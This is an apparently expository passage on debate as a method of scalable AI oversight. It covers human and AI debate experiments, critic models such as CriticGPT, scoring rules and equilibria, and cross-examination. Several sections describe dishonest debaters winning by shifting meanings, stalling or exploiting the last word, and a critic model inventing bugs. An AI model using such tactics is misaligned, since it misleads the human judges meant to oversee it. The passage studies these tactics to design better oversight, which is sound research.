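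One explanation Parrish and colleagues offered was that the two arguments had been written separately, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers produced counterarguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They made one judgement after the opening arguments and another after the counterarguments. For comparison, they also judged questions with quotations but no arguments. Judges could abstain, and halfway through the study the researchers raised the confidence needed for answering to pay better than abstaining from 60% to 75%.

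| Correct answers, with abstentions counted as not correct | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, weak incentive to abstain | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| With arguments, weak incentive to abstain | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only, strong incentive to abstain | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| With arguments, strong incentive to abstain | 60.6% | 64.7% |

Under the weak incentive, the counterarguments didn't help. Under the strong incentive, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the counterarguments, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw no arguments, so most of the gain probably came from a second look. None of the differences between seeing and not seeing arguments was statistically significant.

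Bad writing doesn't easily explain this. Parrish and colleagues rated the arguments and counterarguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 85 to 90% of the counterarguments clearly responded to the opposing argument. They think the questions are a more likely explanation. Some had one plainly right answer, so a writer defending the wrong one had to quote out of context or lie. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and writers could make a good case for either answer. The researchers suggest that debate may suit technical questions better.

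The experiment also stopped after the opponent's attack, earlier than the exchange in the hotel example. Nobody had to answer the attack, so no defender had to invent anything like the footpath. The experiment is good evidence that adding a round of rebuttals isn't enough by itself, but weak evidence about a full exchange between debaters who can plan several turns ahead.

AI debaters gave a similar result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. But in the one-turn version, the judge reads one argument for each answer and no rebuttals, so the researchers could compare debaters with pairs of consultants, models trained to persuade without an opponent, in exactly the same format. Judges were more accurate with the debaters. Competition during training had apparently made the arguments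 more useful even though nobody got to reply. Adding a turn for the judge to read and training against an opponent are therefore separate changes, and in this experiment the second mattered more. (Longer debates between strong debaters are a matter for the discussion of training.)

### Critics, and critics of critics

While these experiments tested arguments for fixed answers, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI were training language models to write single criticisms of short summaries, using criticisms written by people. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In an earlier version of the experiment, people found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four model criticisms and 1.31 with eight, and took about the same time in each case.

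People reading the criticisms could check them against the text and discard the bad ones. When Saunders and colleagues tried to do without these readers, the results were worse. They tested a simple two-step debate on pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead. A model criticised each summary, a score estimated how helpful people would find each criticism, and the summary with the less damaging criticism won. Generating more criticisms and keeping the best one improved the choice, but it never became as accurate as asking the model directly whether a summary contained a flaw.

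A likely reason is that the score favoured trivial criticisms that were easy to confirm. For a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, the top-scoring criticism was that "principals" should be "principles", which is correct but has almost no bearing on whether the summary is misleading. Saunders and colleagues thought a model trained to judge how serious a flaw is might do better, and that debate might still work with larger models.

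*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained by RLHF to point out mistakes in computer code. Contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT and rated criticisms of it. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors did, and on code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second reviewers who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism marked answers down this far only 6% of the time.

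CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Criticisms that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. An imaginary bug works like the passport objection. It lowers the judge's opinion of good code. Someone who knew the code could answer it in a sentence, but the format gives them no turn to reply. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT partly made up for this by often deleting its comments. Their criticisms contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own, though more than those written by people alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that one step of criticism may be much weaker than a procedure with several steps, such as debate.

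More recent work adds the missing step by having someone criticise the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation becomes easier at each level. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a multiple-choice question and writes a critique that comments on them and gives their own answer. At the second, another person reads the two answers and two of these critiques. At the third, the evaluator also reads two second-level critiques. The study had 32 participants, and each test had 64 questions. The last three rows of the table come from tests with harder questions, in which AI models wrote everything that the participants evaluated.

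| Human accuracy | No critique | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, evaluating people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics, evaluating people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematics, evaluating a smaller AI model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, evaluating a larger AI model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, evaluating a smaller AI model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

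The first critique brought the largest gain in every row. The second level added less, and some of what it added came from having more people look at the question. Wen and colleagues checked this by comparing the critique of critiques with a majority vote among first-level critics that took about the same total effort. Across five tests, the critique of critiques scored 0 to 4 points higher. The third level helped when people evaluated other people, but slightly hurt when they evaluated AI models. With 64 questions, these drops amount to only one to three answers, so they may be noise, but the results give no evidence that people can supervise AI models better simply by moving up another level. Wen and colleagues also report that the AI models they tested were poor at higher-order criticism.

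The experiment tests whether critiques are easier to judge than answers. Debate also depends on this, but none of these critics was trying to win, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a critic gains by misleading the judge.

AI developers have also used critiques of critiques in training. In their work on the mathematical model DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues (2025) used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as debate-like. The second check addresses a weakness seen in CriticGPT, which is that rewarding a critic only for finding faults also encourages it to invent them. Mathematics suits this method because a disputed step in a proof is usually right or wrong, which may not be true of a disputed reading of a story.

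### The last word

Nobody replies to the final statement in a debate, however many turns it has. An opponent who speaks last can defeat a true claim with an objection that has a good answer, and a defender who speaks last can save a false claim with an invented fact. Adding a turn gives this advantage to the other side.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how large the advantage of moving last can be. The second player always revealed the last pixel. In four-pixel games where the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving last and 51.0% otherwise. When the liar had to name a digit, those rates were 86.7% and 83.8%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 3, apparently because there is less to gain from a final surprise when the liar is held to a fixed claim.

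One remedy that Irving and colleagues suggest is to run each debate twice with the order reversed, but this doubles what the judge has to read. A debate could also give extra points to the side without the last word, as Go does for the player who moves second. The judge would then have to award points instead of just naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues aren't sure how to ask people for such scores.

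The last word matters less if the judge's opinion has already settled, which Irving and colleagues' test of asking for it after each statement would reveal. Suppose one debate produces the probabilities

0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.82, 0.85, 0.84

and another produces

0.80, 0.30, 0.75, 0.35, 0.70, 0.30.

In the first debate, the judge's opinion moved a lot early on and then hardly at all, so it probably made little difference who spoke last. In the second, every statement reversed the verdict, so the last speaker won, and one more turn would probably have reversed it again. Failing the test is strong evidence that a debate was too short or that the judge can't decide the question by this method.

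Passing this test is weaker evidence. If the hotel's critic had raised only the website, the judge's belief would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.6 and then settled at 0.7, because the critic had nothing more to say about it, even though the claim was false. Parrish and colleagues found something similar with real people in their second experiment, in which judges answered twice. Under the weak incentive to abstain, the share of correct answers barely changed after the counterarguments, and about a fifth of the answers were wrong each time. Individual judges may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which the totals would hide. But a stable opinion can also mean that the debaters missed the objection that mattered, or that the judge had stopped listening.

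## When the surviving argument is also the true one

An argument can survive every objection because it is true, or because nobody can show the judge what is wrong with it. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Vojtěch Kovařík imagines someone in the Middle Ages judging a debate about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Kovařík says he wouldn't know which side to bet on, however well the debaters argued.

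A surviving argument is also true only under certain conditions. For every bad argument, there must be an explanation of its flaw that the judge can follow. False objections to good arguments must not persuade the judge equally well. The debaters must be able to find the right explanation, have an incentive to give it, and have enough turns to finish it.

### Whether every bad argument has a defeater

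The first condition goes back to a conjecture about outcomes. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asks whether a world could be terrible by our own values without anyone being able to explain to us why. Such a world seems possible at first, because people can understand only a limited range of descriptions, and a powerful AI system might build a world whose bad parts are too complex to describe.

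Armstrong argues that a summary would still be possible. Our values come from us, so some procedure must exist for working them out, even if it has to predict what we would want after long reflection. A trustworthy AI could then tell us roughly which value the world violates and how the procedure arrived at it. Armstrong doubts that the world would violate *our* values at all if even this were impossible.

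That makes the conjecture almost true by definition but also limits its use. A summary can be correct without giving the listener any way to check it. Armstrong assumes a trustworthy speaker, and he is very sceptical that anyone can build such a system. A debater, by contrast, has a reason only to be persuasive.

Demski's argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to replace the trustworthy speaker with an opponent.

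1. A sufficiently bad proposal has a defeater.
2. Training an AI system just to produce defeaters won't work, because it would learn to argue persuasively against good proposals too.
3. A bad defeater is a bad argument, so it has a defeater of its own, and the same holds at every later level.
4. A debater who uses a bad argument at any level therefore gives the opponent an opening. If the scoring makes this costly enough, debaters will do better with good arguments.

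The judge in this argument has blind spots but can recover from them. In the discussion under the post, Demski imagines someone who wants a short route between several cities but approves any route that the AI system calls "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking the distance. If an opponent points out the trick, the person will check. Extra turns of debate therefore correct the judge's mistakes in Demski's version, whereas in the PSPACE theorem they let a flawless judge settle harder questions.

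Even if every bad proposal has a counterargument that defeats it, the debate has to be about the proposal. A commenter pointed out that people may ask how much a policy would improve some measure when they should ask whether to adopt it. Unless the rules let the opponent challenge the question, a debater could win with an accurate figure even if the policy would do terrible damage elsewhere.

### False defeaters and the price of a challenge

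In Demski's argument, every bad argument has a defeater, but good arguments may also have *false defeaters*, which persuade the judge that a good argument is bad. A false defeater is itself a bad argument, so by assumption it has a true defeater. But if that true defeater also has a false defeater, and so on without end, neither side ever runs out of persuasive replies.

Demski points out that such a game may have many equilibria. If everyone else is honest, a debater does better by being honest too, because an honest opponent concedes when shown a true argument that defeats its claim. Against dishonest opponents, a true statement may be just as open to attack as a false one, so a debater has no particular reason to prefer it.

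Demski designed the scoring rule to favour the honest equilibrium. A debater gets +1 for defeating the previous statement, −2 for being defeated and 0 for conceding. These scores add up over the debate, so a debater who has already been caught lying can still lose more by lying again. In a debate with a single verdict at the end, a losing debater has no such reason to stop lying.

To see when a challenge pays, let s be the chance that it persuades the judge, t the chance that the opponent has a persuasive reply, and p the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can give it. Ignoring anything after the reply, the challenger can expect to score

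s − 2(1 − p)t.

If the debate is unlikely to end at that moment, p is close to 0, and the challenge is worth making when s is more than twice t. The table compares this rule with a zero-sum version in which the loser of each exchange loses 1 point. It uses invented probabilities and sets p to 0.

| The opponent has just | Challenge persuades (s) | Reply persuades (t) | Expected score if defeat costs 1 | Expected score if defeat costs 2 |
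|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied, and has a weak false reply | 90% | 30% | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| lied, and has a better false reply | 90% | 50% | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| told the truth, which is fairly easy to defend | 50% | 90% | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| told the truth, but every reply persuades the judge | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.0 |

The last row shows why Demski wanted the larger penalty. With a 1-point penalty for defeat, a false challenge breaks even on average, and any chance that the debate will end before the reply makes it profitable. If p = 10%, the challenger expects to gain 0.1 points. With a 2-point penalty, the same challenger expects to lose 0.8 points and should concede.

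But in the second row, the opponent has lied, and the debater has a true objection that would persuade the judge 90% of the time. Under the larger penalty, the debater still does better by conceding, so the lie wins. For the rule to work in general, Demski says, even the easiest lie should be at least twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. That condition is hard to meet, since some lies are much easier to tell than others.

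Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was serious. Shah also objected more generally that if *every* statement has a persuasive answer, nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. For any honest strategy, some partly dishonest strategy will score the same, so no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

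Because of this objection, Demski conceded that he had given little support for departing from zero-sum scores. Shah instead assumes that persuasive false replies eventually run out. If they run out before the debate ends, the honest side has the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium.

Demski wasn't willing to assume this. He thought it safer to assume that a convincing reply exists to any argument. He still hoped that true defeaters are easier to find than false ones, so that training might produce honest debaters before skilled liars. This may be right about the course of training, but it doesn't guarantee that debaters will be honest at equilibrium.

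### Why the rewards should add up to zero

Kovařík also sees debate as a way to expose hidden flaws, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about scoring. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, he considers a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. This might improve an ordinary discussion by encouraging both sides to be clear.

Suppose one debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. In Kovařík's example, mentioning it raises the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. To fill in the rest, let the debaters be evenly matched, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1, and let the debater who mentions the flaw win 55% of the debates in which the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw, the expected score is

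0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09.

If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, we subtract another 0.10, which leaves −0.01. Saying nothing scores 0 on average, so the debater keeps quiet about a fatal flaw.

Demski's rule creates a similar temptation, because each successful challenge gives one side 1 point and takes 2 from the other, leaving the pair a point worse off. Two debaters who never challenge each other lose nothing. Demski says that if false defeaters are always available, the game is like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both do better if neither does. With zero-sum rewards, debaters can't raise their combined score by cooperating.

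Zero-sum debate doesn't always need a liar, because the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed allow both debaters to defend the same answer. In defence of his own rule, Demski had argued that it does, and that developers therefore couldn't add a separate penalty for lying if they found a way to detect it inside the model. When Shah pointed out that both debaters can be honest if they choose their answers at the same time, Demski said he had overlooked this.

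Zero-sum scoring is the better choice by these arguments, though it doesn't rule out all cooperation. A commenter on Kovařík's post observed that debaters with opposite goals can still work together if they disagree about the facts. In Kovařík's example, someone wants to eat what they think is chocolate, and an enemy who thinks it is poison wants them to eat it too. He expects this to happen rarely when the debaters are copies of one model, since they should have the same beliefs.

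### An argument the judge can check piece by piece

Shah thought Demski's argument was close to an older idea, *factored cognition*, which holds that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. He distinguished two versions of this idea in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

- **Strong factored cognition.** For any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into smaller questions and combine the answers to get the right result.
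- **Weak factored cognition.** For any question with a correct answer, there *exists* a tree of smaller questions that supports it. A person can verify the answers at the ends of the tree, and can verify every other answer by assuming that the ones below it are correct. The person never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

The strong version requires a person to find the tree, while the weak version only requires them to check it. For example, someone might never think of counting primes by repeatedly halving the range, but could still check that the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Debate needs only the weak version because the debaters do the searching, but they have to be powerful enough to find the whole tree.

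Under these assumptions, the honest side always wins. Suppose Alice gives the correct answer and states the smaller answers that support it. Bob must either concede or dispute one of them. If he disputes one, Alice supports it in the same way, and the debate moves one level down the tree. Since the tree is finite, Bob eventually has to dispute something the judge can verify, and he loses. Honesty is therefore an optimal strategy for Alice.

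Demski objected that Bob might refuse to follow Alice's tree. Suppose Alice argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob replies that he doesn't know, but one must be, because his own argument is sound. If she then disputes 2 + 3 = 6, Bob can support it with 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without reaching a statement the judge can check. The proof therefore needs a rule that makes Bob attack a particular step. Shah suggested that the debaters could also explore both trees side by side, which would take about twice as much work.

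Demski and Shah also disagreed about what a "correct" answer is. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the true answer is fish, no argument available today could establish it. Shah replied that a debater should answer that nobody can know, or perhaps guess based on what the Greeks usually ate. A person would be justified in believing such an answer after plenty of thought. So even when debate works, it produces informed judgement, which can fall short of the truth when the evidence is lost.

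Shah claimed that Demski's assumptions imply weak factored cognition, but he later dropped the claim. To build the tree, he had to include the statement "there is no defeater", which the judge would accept because the opponent had conceded. Demski pointed out that the judge can't verify that statement, since it depends on how well the opponent searched.

Assuming that debaters can find the best counterargument is also demanding. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that the original framework required the honest debater to simulate exponentially many computing steps. A debater with less computing power may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem, but Buhl and colleagues still list a solution to it as something debate needs, along with good human input and guarantees that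 training explores enough.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

In the earlier dispute about the primes up to 20, the judge accepted Alice's figure of four for the primes up to 10 without counting them, because Bob had accepted it. In a dispute about the primes up to a trillion, the judge would test one number and accept about 40 undisputed figures without checking them.

Demski explains that this amounts to telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest, without needing to know which. When the debaters disagree, the judge withholds belief and follows the dispute, and when they agree, the judge moves on. Without this shortcut, the judge would have to examine the entire tree.

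Suppose the assumption is false. Alice says that there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob says ten. The true number is eight.

| Range | Alice's count | Bob's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The debaters disagree only about the numbers from 11 to 20, and they narrow the dispute to whether 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Alice. The judge has made no calculation mistakes, but now believes that there are nine primes.

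At equilibrium this wouldn't happen, because Bob could have answered eight and won by disputing Alice's figure for 1 to 10. So the assumption is reasonable once the debaters play optimally. But judges also have to give verdicts during training, when both debaters may be wrong, and Demski wanted them to assess each claim on its merits rather than assume that one of them is right. He acknowledges that such a judge can settle only questions whose answers have short, checkable explanations, roughly the class NP.

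A commenter replied that this gives up too much, because if the judge can't trust undisputed claims, people would have to run an enormous number of debates to confirm one complicated answer. As a compromise, Demski suggested building up trust in stages. Developers would first train debaters on questions the judge can assess without trusting undisputed claims. In the next round, the judge could use these debaters' help to check harder claims. He didn't offer a training method that would ensure each stage was reliable.

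Some experiments make the assumption true by design. *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's later work on debate, describes a setup in which one expert honestly defends the correct answer throughout, while the other defends a clearly worse one. Irving and colleagues likewise chose in advance which player would be honest in their game with handwritten digits. This is a sensible way to test whether honesty can win, but it doesn't measure how often two trained debaters will argue for the same falsehood.

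### Debates about features

A debater who has found the right explanation can still lose if the debate is too short to give it. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose measuring a debate's accuracy by its *debate error*, the distance between the most persuasive answer, which wins, and the truth. A debate is *truth-promoting* if its error is zero whenever the debaters play an equilibrium, whatever the world is like, and ε-truth-promoting if the error in those cases never exceeds some number ε.

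They study a simple game called a *feature debate*. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each possible world was to begin with and correctly updates this on the revealed features. If b is the judge's final belief, a debater who answered a against an opponent who answered a′ scores

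|b − a′| − |b − a|,

so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

One of their difficult questions is whether several features all have the value 1. The features are like coin tosses, with heads as 1. In this example, ten fair coins all land heads, and the question is whether the first four did. The true answer is yes, but the judge starts with a probability of 1/16. A debater who wants to raise this probability reveals one of the first four coins each turn, which doubles it, while a debater who wants to keep it low reveals one of the other six, which doesn't change it.

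| Coins each debater reveals | Judge's final belief | Optimal answer | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Alice and Bob have two turns each. Alice gives the true answer, 1, and Bob answers 1/4. Alice reveals two of the first four coins, and the judge ends at 1/4. Bob's answer matches the judge's and Alice's is 3/4 away, so Bob wins by 3/4. Both debaters argued as well as they could, and neither said anything false about a coin. Alice loses because she needs four turns to prove her answer and has only two.

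The pattern in the table holds more generally. Kovařík and Carey prove that a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more features than each debater can reveal, because either debater can then show the judge everything relevant. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the worst-case error can reach the maximum of 1, and the average error can be 1/2.

This judge, however, draws no conclusion from Bob's choices. If any of the first four coins had landed tails, Bob could have shown it and proved Alice wrong. A judge who assumed Bob would do so could infer from his silence that all four landed heads. Irving and colleagues rely on this inference in their photograph game, where each debater can reveal only one pixel. If Alice describes a pixel falsely, Bob can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he admits that she is right.

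Debaters in the feature game can't make general claims such as "the first four are all heads", which the opponent could refute with a single coin. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably essential to debate, because they save time and commit the debater to a consistent story. Their result is therefore more of a warning about debates in which each side only presents evidence than about debates in which each side has to challenge the other's claims.

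General claims may not be enough against stalling. In another example, Bob can reveal an unlikely problem that makes Alice's answer look false, and Alice has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely solution. A harder problem might take several turns to explain away. If Alice needs four turns to make her case and three more to answer each of two problems, she needs ten turns in total, while Bob needs only two to raise the problems.

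Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But a debate can pass this test and still produce a badly wrong result. In the coin example, the judge reaches the same belief whoever speaks first, even when the error is 7/8.

Debate is more promising for questions on which the pieces of evidence are independent. Kovařík and Carey measure such evidence in *log-odds*, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50% and independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose two facts support "yes", with strengths 2 and 1, and eight facts support "no", each with strength 0.5. If each debater reveals two facts, the judge ends at 2 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, or an 88% probability of "yes". All ten facts together give 3 − 4 = −1, or 27%. The debate gets this question wrong for the same reason that Bali beat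 Alaska despite Alaska's many small advantages, but here we can calculate the size of the error, which depends on the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to present.

If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can also work out the most that the remaining facts could change the total, since no later fact can be stronger than the last one that side revealed. Here the two sides' last facts had strengths 1 and 0.5, and six facts remain. If the judge knows there are ten facts in all, the full evidence can't differ from the current total by more than 6 × 1 = 6. That limit is too large to settle this question, but it shrinks as the remaining facts become weaker or fewer.

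## How a debater escapes refutation by changing what it meant, and how cross-examination responds

A counterargument can refute a claim only if the claim has a fixed meaning. If Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, she can't later say she meant something else by "nine". Claims in ordinary language are easier to reinterpret, as four researchers at OpenAI found when they had people debate physics problems in late 2019.

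### The physics debates

If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers sound, the physicist has little reason to get them right. In their 2020 *Writeup*, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving worried that the same would be true of an AI system that knew more physics than any human. They therefore had people who understood physics well play the AI debaters, one honest and one defending a worse answer, with less knowledgeable people as judges.

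The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The team chose questions that the debaters could explain as well as answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but nobody could say why.

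They first planned to measure whether debates made online workers more accurate than a single explanation did, but a small improvement wouldn't have shown the systematic advantage for honesty that the theory predicts. They instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

Free-text debates fell well short of this, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had answered. The dishonest side could also break the problem down misleadingly using only true statements, leaving the honest side to try to find flaws in the breakdown.

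Closer reading might not have helped. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake doesn't know which accusation to look into. The physicists do know, so the team tried to use that knowledge.

### Recursion on one disputed claim

The first repair was to make each round of the debate about a smaller claim than the last. The rules worked as follows.

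1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in 250 characters at most.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debater who made the argument concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
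5. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches its limit of rounds. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Both debaters write at the same time and must make a positive case, so neither can frame the question alone. The verdict depends on one narrow claim, so a debater can no longer win by talking about something else.

Under these rules, judges were still unsure how to interpret a concession. Suppose Bob, the honest debater, has a 90% chance of winning. Alice gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, even a bad one. If Bob expects to win 85% of debates about that objection, but would still have a 90% chance of winning after conceding it, he should concede. The team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any objection a debater conceded, but the team was fairly sure that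 this instruction wasn't quite right.

Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder. Barnes told Filan about a later rule, under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. If each choice loses a debater 0.05 points and a win earns 1, Bob can make six choices, reach the flaw in Alice's argument and still finish with 0.7 points. If Bob's argument has no flaw, Alice can keep searching it, but she loses points with each choice and will never win them back.

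### One claim with two meanings

Once the debaters had to argue about a specific claim, the dishonest side began to change what the claim meant. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She supports this by saying that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10.

If Bob disputes the second count, Alice says the two primes are 5 and 7. If he says she counted 5 twice, she replies that the second range obviously starts after 5. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but no single meaning of "between" makes her whole argument work.

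In general, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is ambiguous between a true claim that doesn't imply Y and a false claim that does. When Bob challenges either step of the argument, she adopts the reading on which that step holds. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The problem came up in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and air weighs almost nothing, so losing the air hardly changes the displacement. The table uses invented figures for a 90-kilogram iceberg with its bubble below the waterline.

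| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 litres | 90 litres |
| Air | 20 litres | 0 litres |
| Total | 90 litres | 90 litres |

The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the water will spill over only if the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, increases. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice. If he denies that the water will spill over, she says she meant the whole iceberg.

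Bob can try to explain this to the judge, but he has 250 characters to compare two uses of a phrase from different rounds, and the judge may never have thought about displacement before. *Writeup* reports that such explanations might work sometimes but weren't reliable. The judge also can't just rule against vague debaters, because honest ones are vague at that length too. In this example, Bob could ask which meaning Alice intended. In a harder one, her explanation would contain more ambiguous terms, and she could keep changing what she meant until the judge ran out of time.

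### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes's first idea was to make debaters write down at the start every claim they might need. But a debater can't prepare for every line of attack. *Cross-examination* grew out of a suggestion from Chelsea Voss. Barnes told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Voss, who proposed putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

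1. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, Bob chooses one of her statements and writes a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers at the same length. It knows nothing about the rest of the debate, including which part of the argument Bob has challenged.
4. Bob can put the question to about ten fresh copies and choose one answer to quote to the judge in place of an argument.

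Alice's copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient, whereas a witness in court remembers their earlier testimony and can often guess where a question is leading. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answer that Bob quotes.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copies usually say "only the ice", he challenges the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say "ice and air", he challenges the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Either way, he can quote the answer to stop Alice from switching to the other meaning.

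If Alice has her copies answer at random, with either answer equally likely, the chance that none of ten copies contradicts what she says now is 1 in 1,024. If only 10% of copies contradict her, Bob has about a 35% chance of finding no contradiction among ten. But her copies are then so consistent that he can treat their usual answer as her real meaning and attack the part of the argument that is false under that meaning.

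She might also avoid answering, perhaps by saying the question is badly framed. Bob can then rephrase the question and eventually show the judge that she is being evasive. If she refused to say whether a claim was true, he can quote her refusal when she later relies on that claim. The researchers thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Bob can't ask about everything, so it helps if he can predict what Alice's copies will say. The team assumed that he could, because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies working on different puzzles wouldn't know each other's solutions. The reply was that the debaters would share *activations* (the results of the model's internal calculations) as well as the trained model. It is uncertain how well this would work.

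### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge can't settle questions beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins the debate as it would for a board game.

The halving method shows how ambiguity contributes to this limit. In a dispute about a long calculation, Alice has to describe its state at the halfway point. If the exact state is too long for the judge to read, she can give only a vague description. Some exact states that fit it may follow from the start, and others may lead to her final answer, even though none does both. Bob knows her argument is wrong but can't say which half contains the error, because she hasn't committed to a particular state.

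With cross-examination, debate can decide any question in *NEXP*, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long but that a computer could check in exponential time. Suppose a short rule describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. Nobody could write out the full colouring, and if Bob asked her about two linked points together, she could name two different colours whether or not a valid colouring existed.

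Instead, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first point and another about the second. Neither copy knows which link he is checking, so they can reliably avoid being caught only by following a colouring that Alice fixed in advance. If no valid colouring exists, hers must give the same colour to both ends of some link. Bob finds that link and shows the judge the two answers. If the copies answer at random, he can expose this by asking several of them about the same point.

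*Writeup* applies the same idea to the long calculation. Alice's copies in effect commit her to an exact state at every step, and Bob asks about the few details involved in the first wrong step. One reader found the proof, which is in a separate document, hard to follow. The theorem assumes that Bob can find the bad link or the wrong step among exponentially many, which no real debater could do in general.

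### Whether the new game has an equilibrium

Cross-examination may be a problem for training that aims at equilibrium. Alice benefits if Bob can't predict her answers, but her copies need to agree with each other. Since Bob is also a copy of her, anything that helps her copies coordinate may also help him predict them.

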